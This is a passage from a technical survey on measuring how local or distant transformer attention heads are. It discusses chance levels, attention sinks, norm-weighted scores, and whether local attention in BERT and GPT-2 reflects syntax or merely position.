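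So the choice of window needs a reason. *BOSCH* uses 1,024 tokens because it aims to decide which heads can work with that span, and a head restricted to it would lose any attention beyond it. Someone who wants to know whether BERT's heads track neighbouring words has no such natural cutoff, and should probably report several windows or the whole histogram.

The two scores based on the strongest weight give head B the same result as a pure previous-token head, because they ignore the 20% of its attention that goes to distant tokens. For head C, they depend on small differences between nearly equal weights. These scores are most useful for heads that concentrate on one token at a time.

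### Chance levels and text length

A mean distance of 20 tokens is hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts were. A useful reference point is a head that attends evenly to every token it can reach. In a GPT-style model, token $i$ can reach distances 0 to $i-1$, which average $(i-1)/2$. Averaging this over a text of $n$ tokens gives

$$\bar{D}_{\text{backward}} = \frac{n-1}{4} \qquad\qquad \bar{D}_{\text{two-way}} = \frac{n^2-1}{3n}$$

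where the second formula is for a model like BERT. The table also gives the share of a uniform head's attention that falls within 5 tokens.

| Text length | Mean distance, two-way | Mean distance, backward | Mass within 5, two-way | Mass within 5, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10.7 | 7.75 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 128 | 42.7 | 31.75 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 512 | 170.7 | 127.75 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A head that attends only backward, with no preference among tokens, puts about half its attention within 5 tokens in a 32-token text but only 6% in a 512-token text. Chance levels also depend on the direction of attention. At 128 tokens, the chance level for mean distance is 42.7 in BERT and 31.75 in a GPT-style model, so the same raw score indicates a different degree of locality in each.

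Heads' mean distances can't differ much in very short texts. In a four-token sentence, uniform two-way attention has a mean distance of 1.25, not far from the toy head's 0.94, even though the toy head's attention is strongly weighted toward the previous token. In GPT-2 small, the head with the greatest mean distance scored 14.2, about twice the chance level of roughly 6.7 for a sentence of average length in that study. In passages of 128 tokens, the same score would be less than half the chance level.

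One remedy is to divide the score by its chance level. *The heads hypothesis* uses a score of this kind, on which 1 means uniform attention. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, instead make their distance windows longer in longer texts. But dividing by chance creates the opposite problem for offset heads. A perfect previous-token head has a mean distance of about 1 in any text of reasonable length. Dividing this by the backward chance level gives 0.13 at 32 tokens and 0.008 at 512, so the head appears far more local in the longer text even though its behavior is the same.

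Whether to adjust for length therefore depends on how a head responds to it. *Mixture of Attention Spans* (2024), a paper on making language models more efficient, reports that some heads keep a fixed span as the input grows while others expand with it. These differences can change which layers are better to limit. With inputs of about 4,000 tokens, limiting layers 9 to 11 to a window of about 2,000 tokens gave better retrieval accuracy than limiting layers 17 to 19, but with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the reverse was true. A score from a single length can't show whether a head's span is fixed or grows with the input, so it seems worth measuring at two or more lengths.

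### What averaging discards

Mean absolute distance ignores direction, so a perfect previous-token head and a perfect next-token head would both score about 1. Averaging the signed offsets would be worse, because a head that split its attention equally between offsets of -10 and +10 would score zero, the same as a head that attended only to the current token.

The score also doesn't show why a head attends to a token. The GPT-2 head with the mean distance of 14.2 attends to words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart. It would presumably score as local in a text where the repetitions were close together. Vig and Belinkov found that distant heads tend to spread their attention over more tokens, with a correlation of 0.61 between mean distance and entropy across heads. This head is a clear exception, because its average entropy is only 0.41, which means it typically concentrates on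 one or two tokens.

To tell heads that follow position from heads that respond to content, Vig and Belinkov also measured how much each head's attention varies between sentences:

$$V = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2 \sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all sentences. $V$ is zero if the head produces the same map every time. If each token attended fully to one position in half the sentences and to a different one in the other half, $V$ would be 0.5. A GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token scored 0.004. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, to have enough data for each position, so their scores don't cover variation at longer distances. Unlike a locality score, $V$ measures how much a head's attention changes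 from sentence to sentence, and it needs no grammatical annotation.

A head's attention can also vary from token to token within a text. Suppose one head puts 68% of its attention inside the window for every token, while another puts 95% inside for seven tokens out of ten and 5% for the other three. Both have a window mass of 0.68, but the second head's attention is almost entirely long-range for three tokens in ten.

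Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, found heads of this second kind in newer GPT-style models. For each attending token, they called a head local if at least 60% of its attention fell on the 112 nearest tokens or the first 16 tokens of the text. Some heads were local more than 95% of the time and others less than half the time, while a group in between switched depending on the token. They could treat up to 60% of heads as local without hurting performance on their tests when they fixed each head's label in advance, and up to 90% when the label could change with every token. The difference is a fair indication of how much information is lost when each head gets a single score.

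The median in the peak-lag score can hide even more. If a head's strongest attention falls on the previous token in 51% of examples and 20,000 tokens back in the other 49%, the median lag is 1 and the head gets a nearly perfect locality score. With a mean, a few extreme texts can dominate the score instead. *The heads hypothesis* shows that one BERT head's chance-adjusted scores vary widely between sentences and have a long tail. The head's average was above the paper's threshold of 3, but a significance test could not confirm that the true average was. The test is a sensible precaution against outliers, but it concerns the average, so it doesn't establish what the head does in a typical sentence.

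*BOSCH* also averages the scores within each group of heads that share the same keys and values, because the model saves memory only if the whole group switches to the shorter window. The paper tests models from the Qwen3 family, and the 8-billion-parameter model has four heads per group. If three heads have a window mass of 1 and the fourth has 0.2, the group's score is 0.8, which doesn't show that one of the heads is long-range.

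### Tokens, words and the choice of text

All four formulas count distance in tokens, while most claims about language concern words. Converting token maps to word maps, as Clark and colleagues did, changes the locality scores slightly. For example, in a perfect previous-token head, the second piece of "flightless", "##less", attends to the first piece, which attends to the previous word. After the conversion, "flightless" gives half its attention to the previous word and half to itself.

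If about 8% of words were split, as in their newspaper data, and each split word had two pieces, the perfect previous-token head would have a mean distance of 0.96 words instead of 1. This difference is negligible, but it should grow in texts with many rare names or technical terms, or in languages whose words the tokenizer splits more often. Comparing models with different vocabularies has the same problem, since 20 tokens may cover more words in one model than in another.

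The choice of text probably matters more. Vig and Belinkov took all their sentences from Wikipedia, and they caution that text less encyclopedic in style, such as dialogue or song lyrics, might give different patterns. Lyrics are a good test case for heads that attend to repeated phrases, because choruses contain much more repetition. Vig and Belinkov also used only single sentences, so their scores don't measure attention across sentence boundaries.

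*BOSCH* goes to the other extreme by using needle-in-a-haystack texts, in which a program hides a fact. At the last token of the answer, the model has to use that fact, so peak lag identifies the heads that attend back to it at that moment. The same heads might look quite local in an ordinary paragraph. This choice of text suits a paper about preserving long-range retrieval, but the score describes how a head behaves in one situation rather than a general property of the head.

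### Do the scores repeat?

Locality scores appear fairly stable across different texts. Trott plotted the highest previous-token score in Pythia-14M, the smallest of the models tested, separately for each of ten stories, and the curves over the course of training were very similar. This shows that the most local head scores about the same on every story, but not that all the other heads keep their rank. *Mixture of Attention Spans* reports that heads' spans mostly stay constant across tasks and datasets. Guan and colleagues grouped BERT-large's heads using distance features and found that 94% to 96% of the assignments were stable when they refitted the groups on random halves of the data.

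Changing the formula has a larger effect. Trott also tried dividing attention to the previous token by attention to the current token. Within each model, the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.68. They gave similar results for when previous-token heads appear during training, but different results for where those heads are in the model. A correlation of 0.68 suggests a common pattern, but many individual heads would still change places in a ranking.

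*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* has the most relevant experiment on text length, though it compares whole attention maps rather than locality scores. The maps come from GPT-style models that differ only in their random starting point. For each head, the paper uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with identical proportions, to find the most similar head in the same layer of another model. This similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Longer texts give heads more ways to differ, so a study that used only short prompts would probably overstate how repeatable attention is.

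The same experiment also shows how consistently heads reappear when a model is retrained. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with a different form of weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's weights small, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more repeatable and almost didn't change how well the models predicted text. These figures don't directly measure how repeatable locality scores are. Heads A and C have the same mean distance but very different maps, so a locality score could repeat even where the maps do not.

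Trott tested a locality score with nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, which are GPT-style models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In every case, strong previous-token attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens of text. The curves from different runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99. Curves from models of different sizes still had a correlation of 0.95, presumably because they all start low and rise at about the same time, so the 0.99 is less impressive than it seems. The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Retraining therefore reliably produces a head with a high score, but a head's score in one run is weak evidence about the head in the same place in another.

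For BERT itself, there appears to be no published test of whether distance-based locality scores repeat across training seeds. Such a test should be feasible with the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained with different seeds and released in 2021. Sorting each model's 144 scores and comparing the sorted lists would show whether training produces the same mix of local and distant heads each time. Checking whether particular heads recur would also require a way to match heads between models.

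## How attention to separators and first tokens distorts the score

Suppose a BERT head reads a passage of 128 tokens that ends in [SEP]. From every token, it puts 0.6 of its attention on that [SEP] and 0.4 on the previous token. The previous token is always one step away, while the distance to [SEP] falls from 127 at the start of the passage to 0 at the end, and averages 63.5. The head's mean attention distance is therefore

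$$0.6 \times 63.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 38.5$$

Attention spread evenly over the passage would score 42.7, so by this measure the head barely favours nearby tokens. Excluding [SEP] and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives a mean distance of 1, the same as for a perfect previous-token head. Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] receives more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, so the example isn't extreme.

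The raw score also depends on where the separators are, even when the head treats the words the same way. If there were another [SEP] halfway through the passage and each token attended to the next separator, the mean distance would be 19.3. In a 512-token passage with a single [SEP] at the end, it would be 153.7.

GPT-style models have the same problem with the first token of the text. If a head puts a share $s$ of its attention there, and the rest falls at an average distance $d$, then in a text of $n$ tokens

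$$\bar{D} \approx s\,\frac{n-1}{2} + (1-s)\,d$$

The chance level for backward attention is $(n-1)/4$. A head with half or more of its attention on the first token therefore scores as more distant than a head that attends uniformly, even if the rest goes to the previous token. Vig and Belinkov avoided this by excluding GPT-2's first token, which they found receives 57% of the attention.

### Weighting attention by the size of what it carries

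Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that takes value vectors into account. They rewrote a head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \qquad\qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps that back to the model's full dimension. Token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, whose size is $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$, the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 makes a contribution of size 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.4 and a transformed vector of length 5 makes one of size 2.

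They applied this to BERT-base with 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues. The attention weights showed the familiar focus on [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas, but these tokens generally contributed little because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. The table gives the rank correlation between weight and vector length, which would be -1 if larger weights always went with shorter vectors.

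| Attended token | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | -0.69 |
| [CLS] | -0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | -0.25 |
| All other tokens | -0.06 |

This is better evidence for the no-op hypothesis than the small gradients were, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vectors directly.

They did not calculate a distance score, but their formula extends to one easily:

$$\bar{D}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert\,|i-j|}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}$$

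If the vector for [SEP] is a tenth as long as the others, the head with the raw score of 38.5 now scores 9.2. That is a big improvement, but still oddly high for a head whose only other target is the previous token. [SEP] now has just 13% of the total weight, but it is 63.5 tokens away on average, so it still accounts for most of the mean. The vector would have to be about a hundredth of the usual length to bring the score below 2.

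Norm weighting also changes the score for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length, or 0.69 when special tokens and punctuation are excluded. So if a head attends to both "the" and a rare noun, the score shifts towards the noun's position. This makes sense for measuring how much information moves, but less sense for a head that specializes in finding determiners.

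One test of the weighting used models that translate German into English, with sentences in which human annotators had marked the corresponding words. Choosing the German word with the largest contribution, instead of the largest attention weight, lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer and from 68.5% to 60.4% on average across layers. The weights alone were often misleading because they favoured the token that marks the end of the sentence. The test supports the method, although it concerns attention between two languages and not within one text.

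A vector's length still doesn't fully measure its effect, because two long vectors can cancel out. The formula also covers only attention, but each layer adds the heads' output to the token's existing vector. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) included that existing vector and the rescaling that follows, and found that mixing between tokens affects BERT's representations less than earlier work had assumed. A head can therefore have a clear distance profile, even after norm weighting, but little effect on the layer's output.

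### Attention sinks in GPT-style models

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to let chatbots handle very long conversations. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows as the conversation gets longer. Keeping only the most recent keys and values limits memory use, but this failed badly as soon as the first tokens of the text were dropped.

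Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could attend to only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it could attend to the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

As in the no-op hypothesis, Xiao and colleagues argue that the softmax leaves heads with spare attention. Heads can put it on the first tokens because all later tokens can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues also found that [SEP] serves a similar purpose in most layers of BERT-base. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token in Llama 2 7B often gave the first token more than half of its attention, except in the bottom two layers. A weight of 0.5 at that distance adds about 2,048 tokens to the last token's mean attention distance.

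Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text and 91% did so on random sequences of tokens. The subject matter of the text made almost no difference. A head's mean attention distance, if it includes the first token, should therefore be similar across texts of equal length, partly because the head attends to the first token in each of them. That consistency is not evidence of a stable tendency to attend to near or far words.

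Gu and colleagues also found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has key and value vectors with unusually small norms. It still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which makes the dot products large. They compare it to a bias term, a constant that takes up spare attention and adds little to the output.

### Why sinks form

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In the simplest such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a head put substantial attention on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the head couldn't then use them to calculate the average at the trigger. The head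 must therefore put nearly all its attention at that position on a first token with no content.

In a one-layer model, the proof covers every position except the trigger. In deeper models, it guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that attention can solve the task with no sink if it drops softmax's requirement that the weights sum to 1. The task is artificial, but some real heads work in a similar way.

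*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head in Gemma 7B, a Google model. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to that token. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the paper's example, the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. All of the head's useful attention in that example is at an offset of -1. But most tokens don't follow an apostrophe, so the head's mean distance would depend almost entirely on the length of the text.

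Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also limit how much a model mixes information between tokens. Without that limit, the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart after many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the effect spread much further through Gemma 7B without the beginning-of-sequence token than with it. They also predict stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads put more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. These models differ in more than size, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the differences in attention to the first token make raw distance scores from small and large models hard to compare.

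In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how models build sinks. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, early layers make a few numbers in the first token's vector extremely large. The next normalization step, which rescales each vector to a standard length, makes this vector nearly the same whatever the token was. This happened for over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary when they were placed first. Full stops and line breaks can go through the same process, which probably explains why they also act as sinks.

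They conclude that sinks bias individual heads towards short-range dependencies. If they are right, the raw mean distance is misleading in direction as well as amount, because attention to sinks makes a head look distant while helping it to work locally. They also trained models with a gate that can reduce a head's output depending on the current token. The sinks largely disappeared, with little effect on perplexity. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's proof, because a gated head can output almost nothing without attending to a sink.

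Researchers disagree about whether attention sinks carry information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions an alternative view that the sink is a staging area for information, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information. BERT's separators may also store context.

### A locality score that found columns

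Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, applied a distance score meant to detect a local pattern to small transformers and found attention sinks instead. The paper is mainly about a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update from their immediate neighbours, which learned to judge whether a string such as "id + id * id" is a valid arithmetic expression. It was trained on strings of up to 12 tokens but remained accurate on strings of 1,000.

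For comparison, Wei trained four transformers on the same task. Only the largest, with two layers and 165,953 parameters, also handled 1,000 tokens. Its attention maps showed columns, with almost all attention from every token going to a few positions near the start. If it had learned to process neighbouring tokens as the automaton does, the maps should have shown a band along the diagonal.

Wei's locality score is the mean attention distance divided by the length of the text. It is about 0 for attention along the diagonal and about 1/3 for even attention in both directions. The transformer scored between 0.28 and 0.38, which rules out a local band. But the score can't distinguish columns from even attention, as the five tokens of "id + id * id" show:

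| Attention from every token | Mean distance | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| All on itself | 0 | 0 |
| All on the second token | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Even over all five tokens | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| All on the first token | 2.0 | 0.40 |

A head that always attends to the second token scores as slightly more local than one with no preference, and a head that always attends to the first scores as less local. Wei describes the measured scores as "slightly more dispersed than uniform", but attention on a few columns is far less dispersed than uniform attention and only happens to have a similar average distance. Entropy would have distinguished the two patterns, as the attention maps did.

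It is also unclear whether these columns are sinks of the kind Xiao and colleagues described. Wei thinks that tokens send information to these positions and read an answer back, which is the opposite of a no-op. The paper doesn't ablate the columns or measure their value vectors, and the attention maps alone don't show whether Wei is right. If he is, excluding the columns from a distance score would discard the attention that solves the task.

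### Keep, drop, rescale or weight

Anyone computing a locality score has to decide how to treat attention to separators and first tokens. For the BERT head with 0.6 of its attention on [SEP], the options give very different scores. The last row assumes that the vector for [SEP] is a tenth of the usual length.

| Treatment of [SEP] | Mean distance | Mass within 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 38.5 | 0.43 |
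| Drop it without rescaling | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Drop it and rescale | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Weight by norm | 9.2 | 0.88 |

Keeping every token in the score is the simplest option and requires no judgement about which tokens matter. It is also the right choice for finding out which positions a head needs access to, because a model can depend on a sink that carries no information. However, the score then mostly reflects the length of the text and the position of the separators. Donhauser and colleagues made a practical compromise by counting the first 16 tokens as local. This suits work on saving memory, since a few extra tokens take little space to store, but it would be an odd definition of "nearby" in a study of grammar.

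Dropping [SEP] without rescaling the remaining attention gives a mean distance of 0.4, less than the distance to the nearest other token. The missing attention counts as attention at distance zero, so a nearly idle head looks extremely local. Window mass counts the missing attention as distant, which makes the same head look less local.

Excluding the first token and rescaling the remaining attention removes this distortion but can magnify noise. Suppose a head in a GPT-style model is active at one token in ten, where it attends fully to the previous token. At the others, it puts 0.99 of its attention on the first token of the text and spreads the last 0.01 evenly over the rest. In a text of 128 tokens, rescaling each token's weights separately gives a mean distance of about 28, because the meaningless 1% is scaled up to full weight at nine tokens in ten. Summing the remaining attention across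 all tokens before dividing by its total, as Vig and Belinkov's formula does, gives about 3.5. The second method is better for heads that are usually idle.

Dropping tokens also requires a list of which ones to drop. [CLS] and [SEP] are easy to identify, but full stops and commas are sometimes sinks and sometimes useful clues to sentence structure. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sinks move from step to step and often fall on mask tokens or white space. A rule that excludes the first position would miss these sinks. Norm weighting might still catch them, since they consistently have the smallest norm.

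Whichever tokens are on the list, they should be left out of the score but kept in the model's input. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a fixed beginning-of-sequence token and then removed that token at test time. The attention sink vanished, but the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so any attention maps from that run would come from a broken model.

Norm weighting needs no list of tokens to exclude, and it can reduce a token's influence without removing it. However, it requires the model's weights as well as its attention maps, favours rare words, and leaves [SEP] enough weight to distort a mean distance. It works better with window mass, where the example head scores 0.88, because a small share of distant attention affects that score only in proportion to its size.

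For most questions about BERT, it is probably best to report both the share of a head's attention on special tokens and the mean distance of the rest. The example head would score 0.6 and 1. A head with 0.99 of its attention on [SEP] and 0.01 on the previous token would also have a mean distance of 1, but its special-token share of 0.99 would show that it is idle almost all the time.

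## Whether nearby attention is syntactic attention

Even with separators and first tokens excluded, a locality score is hard to interpret, because grammatically related words are usually close together. A head that always attends to the previous token, like the toy head from the first section, will therefore attend to many related words by accident. A head that follows grammatical relations will also look local, so the two could have nearly the same score.

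Vig and Belinkov measured how close related words are in English Wikipedia. Two adjacent tokens have a dependency relation 42% of the time. This falls to 7% at a distance of 5 tokens and 2% at 10. The average relation spans 3.89 tokens, and 99.8% of relations span 18 tokens or fewer.

### Distance and grammar in GPT-2

To compare attention with grammar, Vig and Belinkov calculated each head's dependency alignment, the share of its attention that connects two tokens with a dependency relation:

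$$A = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,\text{dep}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $\text{dep}(x_i, x_j)$ is 1 if the two tokens have a relation in either direction and 0 otherwise. The formula is the same as for mean attention distance, with $\text{dep}$ in place of $i-j$. The toy head from "she fed the cat", which attends in both directions, has an alignment of 0.50.

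They measured alignment on the same 10,000 sentences as distance, using an automatic parser to identify syntactic relations. They again left out attention to the first token, which makes up more than 97% of the attention in some heads. Mean distance was greatest in GPT-2 small's deepest layers, although it varied a lot between heads, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), where distance was shortest. Across all heads, distance and alignment had a correlation of -0.73, so the more local heads tended to align more with syntactic relations.

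The spacing of related words could produce that correlation by itself, even if local attention is not syntactic. Three hypothetical heads that always attended 1, 5 and 10 tokens back would have alignments of 0.42, 0.07 and 0.02, because that is how often tokens at those distances have a relation. The correlation between distance and alignment would be -0.89, even though the heads' attention would not depend on the words. Vig and Belinkov also connect their result to the lower probability of a relation at longer distances.

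A fairer test would compare each head with the alignment that its distances alone would earn. If $p(d)$ is the share of a head's attention at distance $d$, and $\pi(d)$ is the probability that two tokens at that distance have a relation, then a head that ignores the words should have an alignment of about

$$A_{\text{distance}} = \sum_{d} p(d)\,\pi(d)$$

The difference $A - A_{\text{distance}}$ is the part of a head's alignment that might reflect grammar. Suppose a head has an alignment of 0.20 and attends either 5 tokens back or, when it is idle, to the excluded first token. It would rank far below a previous-token head with an alignment of 0.42, even though its alignment is nearly three times what we would expect from its distance and the previous-token head's is exactly what we would expect. The correlation of -0.73 uses raw alignment, so it doesn't show whether local heads follow grammar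 better than distant heads do.

Extreme locality doesn't guarantee high alignment. One head in layer 0 is about as local as possible, attending mainly to the current token, but its alignment is only 0.04 because a token has no dependency relation with itself. Another head in the same layer spreads its attention roughly evenly over the earlier tokens and has a higher alignment, 0.10.

### The head with the best grammar score

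Head 11 in layer 4 has the highest alignment in GPT-2 small, at 0.42. It attends to the previous token and is the most position-bound head in the model, with attention that barely varies between sentences (0.004). Its alignment equals the rate at which adjacent tokens have a relation, so position accounts for the whole score.

Because relations are most common between neighbours, 0.42 is also roughly the highest score a head could get while ignoring the words. No head in GPT-2 small scored higher. *Derivational Probing* (2025) cites both Vig and Belinkov and Clark and colleagues as evidence that attention weights capture dependency relations. Clark and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for this, because they tested one relation at a time against a fixed offset.

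GPT-2 small may have heads that respond to sentence structure even if their alignment is low. Alignment combines all dependency relations, so a head that specializes in one of them can score low, and structure also involves words with no direct relation. Vig and Belinkov found that head 10 in layer 11 attends from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. In a phrase about the prospects of assistance in another war with Germany, it attends from "Germany" to "prospects". These words have no direct dependency relation, so this attention lowers the head's alignment, but it is probably still useful because the main noun helps predict the verb that comes next. Vig and Belinkov chose the sentences with the strongest attention, though, so their examples don't show how consistently the head does this.

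Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, scored GPT-2 small's heads on sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar. Head 11 in layer 4 had a previous-token score of 0.988, and the next-highest score was 0.533. This is very clear evidence that the head tracks position.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the heads' weight matrices and found a large overlap between the directions in which this head writes its output and the directions from which induction heads compute their keys. An induction head relies on a previous-token head to find an earlier occurrence of a sequence, so the head with the best grammar score in GPT-2 small may well help find repeated text. However, overlapping weights show only that induction heads can read this head's output, and that output overlaps with the keys of many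 other heads too.

### The head with the longest reach

The narrowly focused head with a mean distance of 14.2 tokens is head 1 in layer 5. It attends to words in repeated phrases. Vig and Belinkov described it in 2019, before the term "induction head" was introduced. A replication note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by both its attention pattern and its effect. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and this must make the model more likely to predict that following token again.

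*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes a sentence about Nathan and Mary going to the store, followed by a lone "N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", so an induction head attends from the second "N" to the earlier "athan" and makes "athan" more likely to come next.

Later work calls head 1 in layer 5 an induction head. Yamagiwa and colleagues took 100 random tokens, repeated them to make a sequence of 200, and averaged each head's induction score over 128 such sequences. This head had the highest score in the model, 0.936. The test follows *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which listed four other induction heads but not this one. That paper traced how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence, so its list didn't need to cover every induction head. The induction score uses only attention patterns, so it doesn't test the head's effect on the prediction.

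Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why GPT-2 small has so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. They found that head 1 in layer 5 specializes in repetitions with a long matching prefix, where several tokens in a row have appeared before, while head 5 in that layer mostly handles short prefixes.

The random-token test also shows how little we can learn about the head from its mean distance of 14.2 in Wikipedia sentences. When a block of 100 tokens repeats, the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token is always 99 places back, so the head puts most of its attention 99 tokens away in the second half of these sequences. It behaves the same way in both kinds of text, and the distance changes only because the repetitions are spaced differently.

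This head also shows the limits of variability as a test. Low variability, as in head 11 of layer 4, is good evidence that a head tracks position, but high variability means only that the head responds to the words. It could be responding to grammar, repetition, meaning or punctuation.

### Local and syntactic heads in BERT

*The heads hypothesis* tested BERT's heads for several roles with a single formula. For each role and each token $t$, the paper defines a "sieve", the set $S$ of tokens to which a head with that role should attend. The local sieve contains the tokens up to about two places away, five in all including $t$ itself. The syntactic sieve contains the tokens that have a dependency relation with $t$. For an input $I$ of $|I|$ tokens, the sieve bias score is

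$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_{ts}}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_{tj}} = \frac{|I|}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \alpha_{ts}$$

The two forms are equal because each token's attention weights sum to 1. A score of 1 means that the tokens in the sieve get average attention, and a score of 3 means that they get three times the average.

In the paper, a head receives a role only if a one-tailed test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that its true mean score is 3 or less. The threshold of 3 is partly a matter of judgement, although the average score across all heads and roles was about 2.8 and 3 is the next whole number. The experiment used BERT-base models fine-tuned for four language tasks, with 1,000 inputs per task. Nearly all the results were clear-cut, with only 1.8% of p-values between 0.05 and 0.95.

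The test is a precaution against outliers, but it can miss them. Suppose a head scores 1 (no preference) on 95% of inputs and 60 on the other 5%. Its average is 3.95, above the threshold of 3. The test would not confirm that the mean exceeds 3 with 100 inputs, but it would with 1,000, at a p-value of about 0.01, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the mean.

The threshold also becomes easier to meet as inputs get longer. To score 3 on the local sieve, a head must put half its attention on those five tokens in a 30-token input, but only 12% in a 128-token input. In an input of fewer than 15 tokens, no head can reach 3, because the maximum score is $|I|/5$. The four tasks have inputs of different lengths, so input length might account for some of the differences between them.

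On average, 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local (42.1% to 88.8% across the tasks). The rank correlation between local and syntactic scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. Heads for subjects often overlapped with next-token heads, and heads for direct objects with previous-token heads. This matches English word order, in which a subject usually comes just before its verb and an object soon after it.

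*The heads hypothesis* sensibly concludes that a head which attends to nearby tokens will also attend to related ones, because many related tokens are nearby. The formula makes this almost unavoidable. For example, a 30-token input might have two related tokens for every token, with the previous token being one of them 42% of the time. A head that always attends to the previous token would then have a syntactic score of 15 where that token is related and zero elsewhere, which averages 6.3, more than twice the threshold. Its local score would be 6, so it would count as both local and syntactic even though its attention depends only on position.

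The significance test wouldn't catch the mistake. A previous-token head behaves the same way in every sentence, so its syntactic score would be very consistent and the p-value tiny. The test protects against random error, but the closeness of related words causes a systematic error, which more sentences can't remove.

The figure of 70.9% is also hard to interpret without a base rate. If 70% of all BERT's heads were local by this standard, about 70% of syntactic heads would be local even if the two roles were unrelated. The rank correlations don't depend on a threshold, but they have a similar problem, because attention to a syntactically related neighbour raises both scores.

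### Heads with several roles

Because *The heads hypothesis* tests each role separately, a head can have more than one. In the model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question, one head in layer 7 had eight of the nine detailed roles, including attention to [SEP], to nearby tokens and to several grammatical relations. Heads with many roles were most common in the middle layers for three of the four tasks. Some of these roles are probably double counted, since a head that attends strongly to neighbouring tokens can pass both the local test and several grammatical ones.

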